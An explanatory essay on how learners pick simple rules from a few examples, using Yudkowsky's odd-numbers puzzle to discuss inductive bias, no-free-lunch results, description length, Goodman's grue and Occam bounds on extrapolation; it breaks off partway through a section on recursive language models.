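# How the simplest rule that fits a few examples treats cases unlike them: the "all odd numbers" problem

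## The odd-numbers example and the terms it needs

Concept learning means working out a general rule from examples labeled yes or no. A child does this with the word "bird", and a spam filter does it with emails that users have marked as junk. The examples never cover every case, and usually more than one rule fits them. A common policy is to choose the simplest. This policy causes difficulty with cases that share the one feature the rule mentions but are otherwise mostly unlike the examples.

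Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI safety researcher, gives an example of the problem in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. A teacher has a numerical concept in mind, and a learner asks about one number after another. The teacher answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. Yudkowsky lists four rules that fit these answers. "All odd numbers" is simple. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is simple and also conservative, his word for a rule that accepts few cases. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and more conservative still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is conservative but not simple, since it is just a list. He uses the example to illustrate a worry about AI systems that learn from pictures of smiling faces.

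### Four rules and five new numbers

All four rules give the right answer on all seven examples, but they give different answers on other numbers. Yudkowsky mentions −1 and 9^999. The number 9^999 is 999 nines multiplied together and has 954 digits. It is odd because a product of odd numbers is always odd.

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | 7 | 9 | 23 | −1 | 9^999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
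| All odd numbers | infinitely many | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | no | no | no | no | no |

The rules are nested, so each one accepts everything that the rule below it accepts, and more. They differ only on odd numbers, and the teacher said yes to every odd number in the learner's examples. The teacher's three noes were all for even numbers. A no for a single odd number would have ruled out "all odd numbers".

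The table also shows which further question would help most. Mitchell's *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of a standard machine-learning textbook, recommends asking about a case that half of the remaining rules accept and half reject. Here that case is 9. If the teacher answers yes, asking about 23 separates the two rules that are left; if no, asking about 7 does. Two more answers would therefore pick out one of the four rules, but not one rule from all those that fit, because the list of four is far from complete. For example, "all prime numbers", with no upper limit, also agrees with the seven examples, and it accepts 23 but rejects 9, which no rule in the table does.

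### What a rule covers and what it uses

A *concept*, in this literature, is a rule that gives yes or no for every possible case. The discussion site LessWrong defines it as a membership predicate, which sorts things into inside and outside. A learner that adopts "all odd numbers" therefore counts 9^999 as a member, even if it has never met a number of that size. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* uses nearly the reverse of the Arbital example. In it, 2, 14 and 8 belong to the concept, 3, 23 and 9 do not, and the natural guess is "even numbers".

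A *consistent rule* is one that gives the right answer on every labelled example. Mitchell writes this as h(x) = c(x) for each example x, where h is the learner's rule and c is the concept the teacher has in mind. For the Arbital numbers, this means checking only seven values of x.

Which consistent rules a learner finds depends on its *hypothesis space*, the set of rules it can consider. Two learners given the same seven numbers can therefore get different results. If a learner can consider only four rules (every number, no number, the odd numbers and the even numbers), "all odd numbers" is the only one that fits, so the learner has no uncertainty about the rule. Another learner might be able to consider only unbroken ranges, such as "everything from 3 to 19". None of its rules fits, because any range that contains 3 and 5 also contains 4. Mitchell notes that the human designer usually fixes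 the hypothesis space by choosing how to write rules down, often before there are any examples.

A *feature* is a property of a case that a rule can use. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) opens with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict which papayas will taste good, and who must first decide to judge them by colour and softness. Numbers have many features. The four positive examples are all odd, prime, greater than zero, below 20, and at most two digits long.

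Only two of these five features, being odd and being prime, perfectly separate the yes examples from the no examples. Being positive doesn't help, because 4, 14 and 28 are positive too, and they also have at most two digits. "Below 20" excludes 28 but lets in 4 and 14. The rule "all odd numbers" uses oddness and ignores the other four features. Ignoring features is hardly a fault in a rule, since a rule that required every property shared by 3, 5, 13 and 19 would just list those four numbers.

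The features that the rule ignores determine where it can surprise people. An *unlike case* shares with the examples the features that the rule uses but differs from them in other features. By the five features above, 7 is not an unlike case. The number 9 differs in one feature because it is not prime, and 23 differs in one because it is not below 20. The number −1 differs in two, since it is neither prime nor positive, and 9^999 differs in three, since it is not prime, is far above 20, and has 954 digits rather than one or two. Unlikeness therefore comes in degrees, and it also depends on which features one lists. None of 3, 5, 13 and 19 is a multiple of 7, so if "not a multiple of 7" were on the list, 7 would be an unlike case too.

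### Inside and outside the source of the examples

The standard theory of learning also includes a source that produces the examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David assume a probability distribution over all cases, from which each training example is a random draw. The learner receives only the labeled examples, not the distribution or the true labels of other cases. This source is the *training distribution*, and its *support* is the set of cases it can produce.

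Strictly, the Arbital example has no such source, since the learner picks its own questions. But suppose somebody draws whole numbers from 1 to 30, each equally likely, and the teacher labels them. The support is then the numbers 1 to 30. It includes 7, 9 and 23, so with enough draws the learner will see each of them with its label. The numbers −1 and 9^999 lie outside the support, so further draws will never produce them. *Extrapolation* means judging cases outside the support. A case can be unlike the examples without requiring extrapolation. For instance, 23 is an unlike case, but more data from this source would settle it.

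The distinction matters because Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define a rule's error as the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a fresh draw from the training distribution. If the teacher meant the odd numbers from 3 to 19, "all odd numbers" is wrong about 1, 21, 23, 25, 27 and 29. That is six numbers in thirty, so its error is 0.2. Its wrong answers about −1 and 9^999 don't add to the error, because those numbers have probability zero. If the teacher had meant the odd numbers from 1 to 1,000, the error would be zero, even though the rule would still be wrong about −1 and 9^999.

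The bare list does badly by the same measure. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a predictor that gives the recorded label for any training example and "no" for everything else. It makes no mistakes on those examples, but in their illustration it gets half of all new ones wrong. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" works this way. If the teacher meant all odd numbers, this rule would wrongly reject 11 of the 15 odd numbers between 1 and 30.

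Not everyone defines extrapolation as prediction outside the support. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) contrasts interpolation, in regions where training data are dense, with prediction at points far from the data, which is a matter of degree. In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a sharper definition, in which the task is to predict the label of a new case that lies outside the support. This definition fits the number example better.

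Kong and colleagues point out that this task has no definite solution without an assumption about how the new case relates to the old ones. They assume that only some of the underlying factors change, and that those factors don't affect the label. Someone who has only seen a cow on a pasture can recognise the same cow on a beach, because only the background has changed. With numbers, oddness corresponds to the cow, while size and sign correspond to the background. The seven examples fit both a concept that depends on oddness alone and one that also depends on size. If the teacher's concept depends on oddness alone, yes is the right answer for 9^999. If it also depends on size, the label depends on a factor that has changed, and Kong and colleagues class extrapolation under that condition as impossible.

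How far a new case is from the examples is a poor guide to whether a learner will recognize it. Kong and colleagues prove that recognition can succeed however extreme a change is, if it affects only part of what the learner observes, as a new background does. They require the change to be moderate when it affects everything, as a new camera angle does. Oddness is like the first case, because the last digit determines whether a number is odd, no matter how many digits come before it. For example, 9^999 is odd because it ends in 9.

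*Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a system inferred a periodic formula from training data that covered 0.61 of one period. The formula fixed the answers at many points outside the training region, because each had to have the same value as some point inside it. On average, those points lay farther from the nearest training point than the points whose answers remained open (1.16 against 0.82). A detector that declined to answer distant queries would therefore have tended to decline the ones whose answers the formula fixed. Those answers are fixed only if the formula is accepted. Similarly, anyone who accepts the rule "all odd numbers" can be certain about 9^999, and any remaining doubt is about the rule.

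### The rule the learner adopts and the rule the teacher meant

Asking a learner about 9 or 9^999 can probe which rule the learner adopted, but not which rule the teacher had in mind. The example leaves the teacher's rule open, so it doesn't show that the learner is wrong. If the teacher meant "all odd numbers", then −1 and 9^999 belong to the concept, and the learner with the cautious rule is wrong about 23 and infinitely many other numbers. If the teacher meant the primes from 3 to 19, "all odd numbers" is wrong even about 9, which lies within that range.

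Mitchell explains that any learning algorithm can guarantee at most a fit to the training examples, because the only information it has about the target concept is the concept's value on those examples. Mitchell calls it an assumption that a rule that fits many examples will also do well on unobserved ones.

A study of AI models shows that the two questions can have different answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 puzzles in which a few demonstrations show how one coloured grid turns into another. The solver has to produce the next grid and state the rule in words. The researchers classed a stated rule as "correct-intended" if it captures the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, "correct-unintended" if it works on the demonstrations but uses some other pattern, and "incorrect" if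 it fails on the demonstrations.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the least frequent colours, sorting them by code number and returning the second smallest. This rule fits all the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size, then by colour code, and removed the first two. This rule also fits the demonstrations, but it gave the wrong test grid. Testing on one new grid can therefore miss an unintended rule. Beger and colleagues are careful to say that such rules differ from what the designers intended, not that they are incorrect, and they could identify the difference only because they knew the designers' intention.

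The puzzles also follow the convention that a simple rule built from basic notions, such as objects and number, is a better description than a complicated one. A solver who knows that the designer follows it has some reason to think the simplest rule is the intended one. The Arbital teacher does not state any such convention.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, treats working out what the teacher meant as a separate problem. If a red strawberry, a red apple and a red cherry are examples of a concept and a yellow carrot is not, the concept could be red fruits or red objects. Yudkowsky would like a learner to notice that the teacher could have meant either, and to ask which, even when one is much simpler than the other. For the seven numbers, the learner might ask, "Odd numbers of any size, or only small ones?"

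A commenter on *Identifying ambiguous inductions* argues that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say when faced with two proposed classifications of a new picture, so the difficulty has more to do with the learner's motivation than with its ability to infer. That is a fair point about a learner that already knows a lot about people, since it can use more than the labels. A reply in the same thread observes that the learner must first acquire this knowledge. If a system is still using induction to learn what a "user" is, or what a user wants, it can't rely on already knowing the answer when it meets an ambiguous set of examples.

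## How many rules fit the examples, and what makes one the simplest

Yudkowsky's four rules are a tiny sample of the rules that fit the seven examples. Suppose the only numbers are 1 to 100. A rule is then a yes or a no for each number, so there are 2^100 possible rules. The teacher's labels fix seven of the answers and leave 93 open, so 2^93 rules, or about 10^28, fit the examples. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. If there are n cases and k possible labels, and the learner has seen m of the cases, k^(n−m) rules remain. For any unseen case, those rules split evenly among the k labels.

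The consistent rules split evenly on 23 because changing a rule's answer on 23 alone gives another rule that still fits all seven examples. Each rule that accepts 23 is therefore paired with one that rejects it, and there are 2^92 of each. The same is true of 9, 50 or any other unlabelled number, and it stays true as the teacher labels more numbers. After 92 more labels, two rules are left, and they give opposite answers for the one number still unlabelled.

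Mitchell concludes that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying a case it has not seen. He calls a learner's assumptions its *inductive bias*, and defines them as whatever must be added to the examples for the learner's answers to follow by deduction. For instance, a learner cannot deduce from the seven labels alone whether 9^999 belongs, but it can deduce that 9^999 does belong if it also assumes that the concept depends only on whether a number is odd.

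The bias also narrows the choice of rule far more than the examples do. Seven labels cut the number of rules by a factor of 128, and the bias must cut it by a further factor of about 10^28 to leave a single rule. Yudkowsky makes the same comparison in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* for things with forty yes-or-no features. There are over a trillion such things and more than two to the trillionth power rules for sorting them, so he describes learning as "nearly all inductive bias".

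### The no-free-lunch theorem and its average

In the 1990s the American scientist David Wolpert turned this kind of counting into a result about error, the *no-free-lunch theorem*. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with eight kinds of bowls of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. A learner knows whether six of them are tasty and has to predict the other two, which leaves four possibilities. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one possibility, one right in two, and neither right in one, so averaged over the four possibilities it is right half the time.

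Across all targets on the numbers 1 to 100 that fit the examples, "all odd numbers" agrees with the target on an average of 46.5 of the 93 unlabelled numbers. Every other rule, including "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", has the same average. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the field, states that such results assume every possible truth is equally likely.

That assumption is less neutral than it sounds, because the rules in the average mostly have no pattern. There are fewer than 2^83 strings of under 83 bits, so in any language fewer than 2^83 rules have a description that short. That is less than one in a thousand of the consistent rules. Nearly all the rest have no description much shorter than a list of the 93 open answers. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who made this point and described the uniform average as the definition of a universe in which learning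 is impossible.

Wolpert answered that anyone who relies on a learning method must show that it suits the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has just as much need to justify weighting all targets equally. They keep a weaker result that doesn't depend on averaging over targets, which is that any method that works from data alone does badly on some target where another method does well. The seven numbers are a simple case, since the broad rule and the cautious one give different answers for 23 and the teacher could have meant either. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) states that how well a method generalises depends on how closely its preferences match the targets that actually occur. A preference for simple rules therefore relies on teachers tending to mean simple rules.

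### The two edges of the version space

Mitchell calls the set of consistent rules in a learner's hypothesis space the *version space*. Instead of listing them all, a learner can keep track of only the most specific consistent rules, which accept as little as possible, and the most general ones, which accept as much as possible. If the hypothesis space contains all 2^100 rules, the most specific consistent rule is "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" and the most general is "everything except 4, 14 and 28". The general rule accepts every unlabelled number, and the specific rule accepts none of them.

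A smaller hypothesis space brings the edges closer together. Suppose the learner considers only rules that pick a range within 1 to 100 and accept all the numbers in it, just the odd ones, or just the even ones. There are 7,500 such rules, leaving out the rule that accepts nothing. The teacher's answers then work as follows:

- After yes to 3 and no to 4, the most specific rule is "only 3". There are two most general rules, "all odd numbers" and "everything from 1 to 3".
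- Yes to 5 removes "everything from 1 to 3" and widens the specific edge to "odd numbers from 3 to 5".
- Yes to 13 and then to 19 widens it to "odd numbers from 3 to 19".
- No to 14 and no to 28 change nothing, because every rule still in play already rejects even numbers.

This leaves 82 rules. They all accept 7, 9, 11, 15 and 17 and reject the even numbers, but they disagree about 1 and about the odd numbers from 21 up. The learner could take a majority vote of the rules. It would then accept 23, which gets 78 of the 82 votes, and reject 99, which gets 2. The majority changes from accepting to rejecting between 59 and 61, but only because the numbers happen to stop at 100.

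In this hypothesis space, "all odd numbers" is the most general rule that fits the examples, and "odd numbers from 3 to 19" is the most specific. Naming a range takes extra words, so the broadest rule here is also the shortest, and a learner that prefers simple rules will accept many cases unlike the examples. The shortest rule is not always the broadest, though. "Everything except 4, 14 and 28" is broader than "all odd numbers" but takes longer to state.

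### Counting the bits

The usual measure of simplicity is *description length*, the number of bits needed to state a rule in a given language. A toy language is enough to compare the four rules. Each of its eight basic words, which include "odd", "prime", "between" and "list", takes three bits, and any number up to 31 takes five.

"All odd numbers" is then a single word and takes 3 bits. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" has two words and two numbers, so it takes 16 bits, as does "primes from 3 to 19". The bare list has the word "list", a count and four numbers, so it takes 28 bits.

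The figure for the primes depends on having "prime" as a basic word. A commenter discussing the Arbital article online questions its ranking of the rules, asking whether the list is really more complex than "all primes between 3 and 19". The commenter thinks the list would need more numbers before the prime rule, with the definition of a prime included, became simpler.

If the toy language has no word for "prime" and a definition takes eight words, the primes rule takes 37 bits and the list of four examples takes 28. Each further example would add 5 bits to the list and nothing to the primes rule, so the primes rule becomes shorter than the list at the sixth prime. With four examples, the primes rule falls between the odd range and the list in length, as Arbital has it, only if the idea of a prime takes more than 3 bits and fewer than 15. It may well fall in that range for someone who learned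 about primes at school, but probably not for a learner that has to build the idea from division.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the constant

Another definition of simplicity tries not to depend on a particular vocabulary. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal machine print it. A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other, given the right instructions. Any rule about the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can be written as such a string, with a 1 for each number that fits the rule and a 0 for each that doesn't, so "all odd numbers" becomes 101010, repeating forever. No program can compute this complexity for every string, because some short programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

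The definition still mentions a machine, and the *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of machine matters. Write K_U(x) for the complexity of the string x on machine U. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

Any program for V also works on U if one first gives U instructions for imitating V. The length of those instructions does not depend on x. The same holds in the other direction, so c can be the larger of the two lengths.

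For a very long string, the constant hardly matters. If c is 5,000 bits and the shortest program is ten million bits long, the lengths on the two machines differ by at most about 0.05 percent. In the number example, however, the gap between "all odd numbers" and the odd range is only 12 or 13 bits, as is the gap between the odd range and the list. Instructions for imitating one ordinary programming language in another usually take thousands of bits, so the theorem is compatible with any ranking of the four rules. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that the theorem is reassuring if one fixes two machines and looks at longer and longer sequences, but that if one fixes the sequence first and then picks the machines, the difference "can be literally anything".

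Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, conclude that no fact about which rules are simple is independent of the encoding. They argue that counting the adjustable numbers in a formula does not avoid the problem, because choosing parameters also means choosing an encoding. Their example is the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single adjustable number, α. For any n, there is a set of n points such that, however they are labelled, some value of α reproduces the labels.

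This family also includes a rule that is right on all seven of the teacher's numbers: "accept x if sin(3.1x) is positive", with the angle in radians. It accepts exactly the odd numbers up to 75, then exactly the even numbers from 76 to 150. The number 76 doesn't appear in the formula, and nobody would guess the switch from the examples.

### Odd and "todd"

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the problem of language in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read this as a problem about describing induction, since even someone who knew for certain that past patterns continue would still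 need to know which pattern to continue.

The puzzle also works with numbers. Call a number "todd" if it is below 1,000 and odd, or if it is 1,000 or more and even. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 are todd, and 4, 14 and 28 are not. −1 is also todd, but 9^999 is not, because it is odd and above 1,000.

"Todd" seems contrived because its definition has an arbitrary cut-off, but "odd" would seem contrived to a community that grew up with "todd" as a basic word, along with "teven" for all the other numbers. They would have to explain "odd" as "todd below 1,000 and teven from there on". The table gives the length of each rule in bits in three versions of the toy language, assuming that each version has a three-bit word for switching from one rule to another at a given number, and that 1,000 takes ten bits.

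| Rule | "odd" and "prime" are basic | "prime" needs a definition | "todd" is basic, "odd" is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| All todd numbers | 19 | 19 | 3 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 16 | 37 | 16 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

The odd range is the same length in the last column because odd and todd numbers are the same below 1,000. "All odd numbers" becomes 16 bits longer, which takes it from the shortest rule to one longer than the odd range. That change is small by the standards of the invariance theorem, but it has a large effect on a learner that halves a rule's initial weight for every extra bit. With "odd" as a basic word, such a learner favours "all odd numbers" over the odd range by 8,192 to 1. With "todd" as the basic word, it favours the odd range over "all odd numbers" by 8 to 1, and favours "all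 todd numbers" over both.

### Replies to the puzzle

One reply is that oddness, unlike toddness, is a real division among numbers, which philosophers call a *natural kind*. This reply has some force, because the product of two odd numbers is always odd, whatever anyone calls them, whereas 31 and 33 are todd and their product, 1,023, is not. A defender of "todd" can make the same rule hold for todd numbers only by also changing what "multiply" means.

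The difficulty is that a learner must recognise natural kinds before it has learned much. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Yudkowsky proposes that good concepts draw simple boundaries around dense clusters of things. He concedes that this is "a bit chicken-and-eggish", because one can't measure how densely things cluster without already having drawn some boundaries. The reply also doesn't settle the original disagreement. It may rule out "todd", but a teacher could still mean the odd numbers from 3 to 19, since people often use concepts with arbitrary cut-offs, such as being old enough to vote.

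Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*, the idea that people should prefer terms they have often used in successful predictions. This favours "odd" because nobody has a record of predicting with "todd". But if the switch in "todd" comes at a number larger than any people have ever dealt with, every past success of "odd" would have been a success for "todd" too. The only advantage of "odd" is that people happened to use that word. Entrenchment therefore explains well why a human teacher and a human learner tend to agree, but it gives little reason to think they are right.

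Ebtekar and colleagues prove a formal version of this objection. They treat a learner's past problems as examples in a larger learning problem, where the task is to predict which concept comes next. The same counting argument applies, because even if the learner has seen many earlier concepts in full, each possible next concept appears in equally many of the possible continuations. They illustrate this with imaginary creatures that are each born with a fixed set of answers and die when they give a wrong one. If every set of answers is equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days of tests do no better than chance on a new question on the fourth. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this result weights all possibilities equally, so it is open to the same criticism. It shows that past success cannot justify a bias without prior assumptions, which is a weaker claim than that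 past success is no guide.

A third approach is to accept that simplicity is relative and ask which language a particular learner has. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring a rule by the length of the shortest description that picks it out, given everything the learner already has access to. Someone with a copy of *Hamlet* can pick out the play with the words "text of Hamlet", while someone without one needs the whole text. Earlier, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) argued for a universal bias toward problems whose answers can be compressed. That bias would rule out most of the 10^28 consistent rules, but not "all odd numbers", "all todd numbers" or the odd range, because each is easy to compress.

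Ebtekar and colleagues also suggest how to spot some contrived rules. In their example, a function on the numbers 0 to 18 sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The natural guess is that it sends every number to itself. Taking the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 also fits the examples, but sends 0 to 9. A learner could settle on the natural guess after one example, but has no practical way to single out the other formula before seeing all three, because the formula is built from them.

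This test rules out the bare list of 3, 5, 13 and 19, which also contains its examples, but it does not rule out "todd". The number 1,000 does not come from the examples, and someone who grew up with the word "todd" could settle on it after hearing yes to 3 and no to 4. The only objection to "todd" is that no actual person grew up with the word, which is enough when one person teaches another. When the learner is a machine, the teacher would have to find out which rules are short in the machine's language before predicting its answer for 9^999.

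## What a preference for short rules guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

Which rules are short depends on the language they are written in. If a learner fixes the language before seeing the examples, a preference for short rules provably limits how often the chosen rule will be wrong about new cases from the source that produced the examples. This guarantee holds in any language, including one with "todd" as a basic word. It does not cover 9^999 if the source never produces numbers that large.

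### The Occam bound

The guarantee is called an *Occam bound*, after William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher associated with the advice to prefer simple explanations. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the bound in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, roughly as follows.

Suppose the teacher draws n cases at random and labels them. If a particular rule has error p, meaning it is wrong about a random case with probability p, it gets all n cases right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). For example, if the teacher means the odd numbers from 3 to 19 and draws from the numbers 1 to 30, "all odd numbers" has an error of 0.2. It fits all the cases with probability 0.21 after 7 draws, but only about 0.001 after 30.

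A learner compares many rules, so a bad rule might fit the examples by luck. To deal with this, the proof relies on there being few short rules. If no rule's description is the beginning of another's, so that a reader can always tell where one ends, then the description lengths L, in bits, satisfy the *Kraft inequality*: the sum of 2^(−L) over all rules is at most 1. Therefore, at most 1,024 rules have descriptions of ten bits or fewer.

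Now choose a small probability δ of being misled, and allot a rule of length L the share δ × 2^(−L). Setting e^(−pn) equal to this share and solving for p gives a threshold for each rule. A rule with an error above its threshold survives with a probability no greater than its share, and by the Kraft inequality the shares add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all n examples satisfies

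error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The teacher's rule fits the examples, so the shortest rule that fits them is never longer than the teacher's. The learner therefore needs only as many examples as a rule of that length requires, even if its language can express a vast number of other rules.

For a rule of 10 bits and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 6.93 + 3.00 = 9.93. With 1,000 examples, the formula bounds the error at about 1 percent. With 7 examples, it gives 1.42, which is uninformative because an error can't exceed 1. A textbook chapter, *Occam's Razor*, gives the intuition that a rule loses predictive power as its length approaches the length of the data. Seven yes-or-no labels take only seven bits, so a ten-bit rule is long enough to record them all.

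The three-bit rule "all odd numbers" has a slightly lower limit on its error rate, 0.72 after seven examples, but that is still higher than the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss. The limit also doesn't strictly apply to the Arbital example, because those seven numbers are not random draws.

With more data, the bound lets a learner consider a very large number of rules. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David take the set of all C++ programs of up to 10,000 bits. There are about 2^10,000 of them, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the 10,000-bit limit. Finding the very shortest rule that fits the examples can take an impractical amount of computing, but *Occam's razor* (1987), a paper by Blumer and three colleagues, shows that an efficient method of finding a nearly shortest one is enough for learning.

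The guarantee holds even if the world is not simple. Short rules get a better guarantee because there are few of them. A learner could give any rule a three-bit name, however strange the rule, provided it did so before seeing the examples. Sterkenburg defends a preference for simplicity on similar grounds in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, arguing that a learner must trade some fit for simplicity to get guarantees of this kind, whether or not the truth is simple.

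### Where new cases enter the proof

The proof uses p for both the probability that a random training example contradicts the rule and the probability that the rule will be wrong about a new case. These are equal only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Sterkenburg describes this condition as a kind of assumption that nature is uniform. He adds that if the source of cases changes once the rule is in use, the error that the bound limits may no longer be the one that matters.

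Suppose a teacher draws 1,000 numbers from 1 to 30 and says yes to the odd ones and no to the even ones. By the bound, "all odd numbers" has an error of at most 0.5 percent. "Odd numbers below 31" and "all todd numbers" take more bits to state, so the formula gives them looser limits. But both agree with "all odd numbers" from 1 to 30, so they have the same error, and the 0.5 percent limit applies to them too. The same is true of every other rule that agrees with "all odd numbers" up to 30, however long or contrived. Of the three rules named here, only "all odd numbers" accepts 9^999, and the bound gives no reason to prefer its answer.

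The guarantee weakens gradually as long as every number in use could also have appeared in training. If no number is more than ten times as likely in use as it was in training, the error can grow at most tenfold. The number 9^999 had zero probability in training, so no such factor exists for it and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Shortcuts that accept too much or too little

Yang and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a rule r that agrees with the intended rule f* on every training example but has a strictly shorter description (|r| < |f*|, in bits). Because their lengths differ, r and f* are different rules, so they disagree on at least one case outside the training examples. "All odd numbers" (3 bits) is a shortcut if the teacher meant "the odd numbers from 3 to 19" (16 bits), but not if the teacher meant all odd numbers.

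One of their examples uses networks of points joined by lines. In each positive training example, the points form a single ring, and two marked points sit opposite each other. Each negative example has two separate rings with one marked point in each. The intended rule is "the marked points are opposite each other on one ring", but "the marked points are connected" also fits and is usually simpler to state. This second rule wrongly accepts a ring whose marked points are neighbours.

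In the paper's other example, the shortcut is too narrow. The intended concept is a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones, written 0^n1^n. The learner sees every string of zeros and ones up to length 4, with its label. Only two of those strings belong, 01 and 0011. A rule that lists these two can be shorter than one that checks the order and compares the lengths, so a learner that prefers short rules may choose the list. It would then reject 000111 and every longer string that belongs.

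A preference for short rules can make a learner too cautious as well as too permissive, depending on whether it takes fewer bits to list the positive examples or to state a pattern. In the toy language for numbers, the list of 3, 5, 13 and 19 takes 28 bits and "odd" takes 3, so the learner chooses the broad rule. With two short strings and a pattern that requires counting, the list may be shorter.

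### How many examples it takes to get the rule right everywhere

A list of the positive examples gets longer as they accumulate, while the general rule stays the same length. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) study when this is enough for perfect extrapolation. Their learner sees the label of every string up to some length and returns the simplest rule consistent with those labels. A 1967 result by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold implies that, under mild conditions, such a learner eventually finds the right rule and keeps it, but the result doesn't give the length at which this happens.

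Chen and colleagues find what length of example is enough for *finite automata*, which are simple machines that read one symbol at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in. If the teacher's rule needs c states, a learner that prefers automata with few states can learn it from the strings up to length 2c − 2. Recognising odd numbers in binary takes two states, because the machine only has to remember whether the last digit it read was a 1. The seven strings of up to two digits, counting the empty string, are therefore enough for the learner to be right about 9^999, which has 3,167 binary digits.

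The odd numbers from 3 to 19 need nine states, so the formula requires all strings of up to 16 binary digits, which means every number up to 65,535. The learner can't determine from the examples alone whether it has enough of them. It also needs to be given the largest number of states that the teacher's rule might need.

No finite automaton can recognize the pattern 0^n1^n, because it would have to count without limit. The pattern can be described by a *context-free grammar*, a richer kind of rule that also handles nested brackets. For these grammars, the learner still finds a correct rule eventually, but Chen and colleagues prove that no computable formula turns the length of the teacher's rule into a length of examples that is always enough. If there were one, a program could decide whether any two grammars describe the same strings by comparing them up to that length, and no program can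 do this in every case.

These results also require a label for every string up to the given length, which is much more than a random sample, let alone seven hand-picked numbers.

### Rules that depend on irrelevant context

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem for problems where the right answer depends on only part of each case. If a rule that may use the whole case fits the training cases and is shorter than every fitting rule that uses only the relevant part, it must depend on irrelevant context. It gets at least one training case right but answers that case differently once everything irrelevant is removed.

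The proof is by contradiction. Suppose removing the irrelevant parts of a case never changed the whole-case rule's answer. Then the same rule, applied to the relevant parts alone, would still fit all the examples. It would be a restricted rule of the same length, but by assumption every restricted rule that fits the examples is longer.

In the number example, suppose the teacher means "odd", so only the last digit matters, and the learner's language has a short word for "prime" but none for "odd". The learner adopts "all prime numbers", which fits all seven answers. By the theorem, this rule must go wrong on the last digit of one of the seven numbers, and it does, accepting 19 but rejecting 9 although both end in 9.

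This also suggests a remedy, which is to include the relevant part of each case in the examples as a case of its own. A strictly shorter rule of this kind then can't fit them. Here the teacher would have to add 8 and 9, and the label for 9 would rule out "all prime numbers". The remedy is incomplete because a learner might still pick a context-dependent rule of equal or greater length.

### An experiment with language models

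Yang and colleagues tested the idea on small language models that evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For example, add(square(double(2)), 1) is 7, because double(2) is 4, the square of 4 ends in 6, and 6 + 1 is 7. Evaluating an expression step by step produces a trace, which records every call and returned value.

Two models with the same six-layer design trained on the same expressions, with traces of up to 595 tokens, where a token is a word, digit or symbol. One model read the whole trace so far at every step, as a language model does in ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The other, a recursive model, solved each subproblem in a fresh context containing only that subproblem and passed back only the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

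| Length of trace, as a multiple of the training limit | Reads only the current subproblem | Reads the whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

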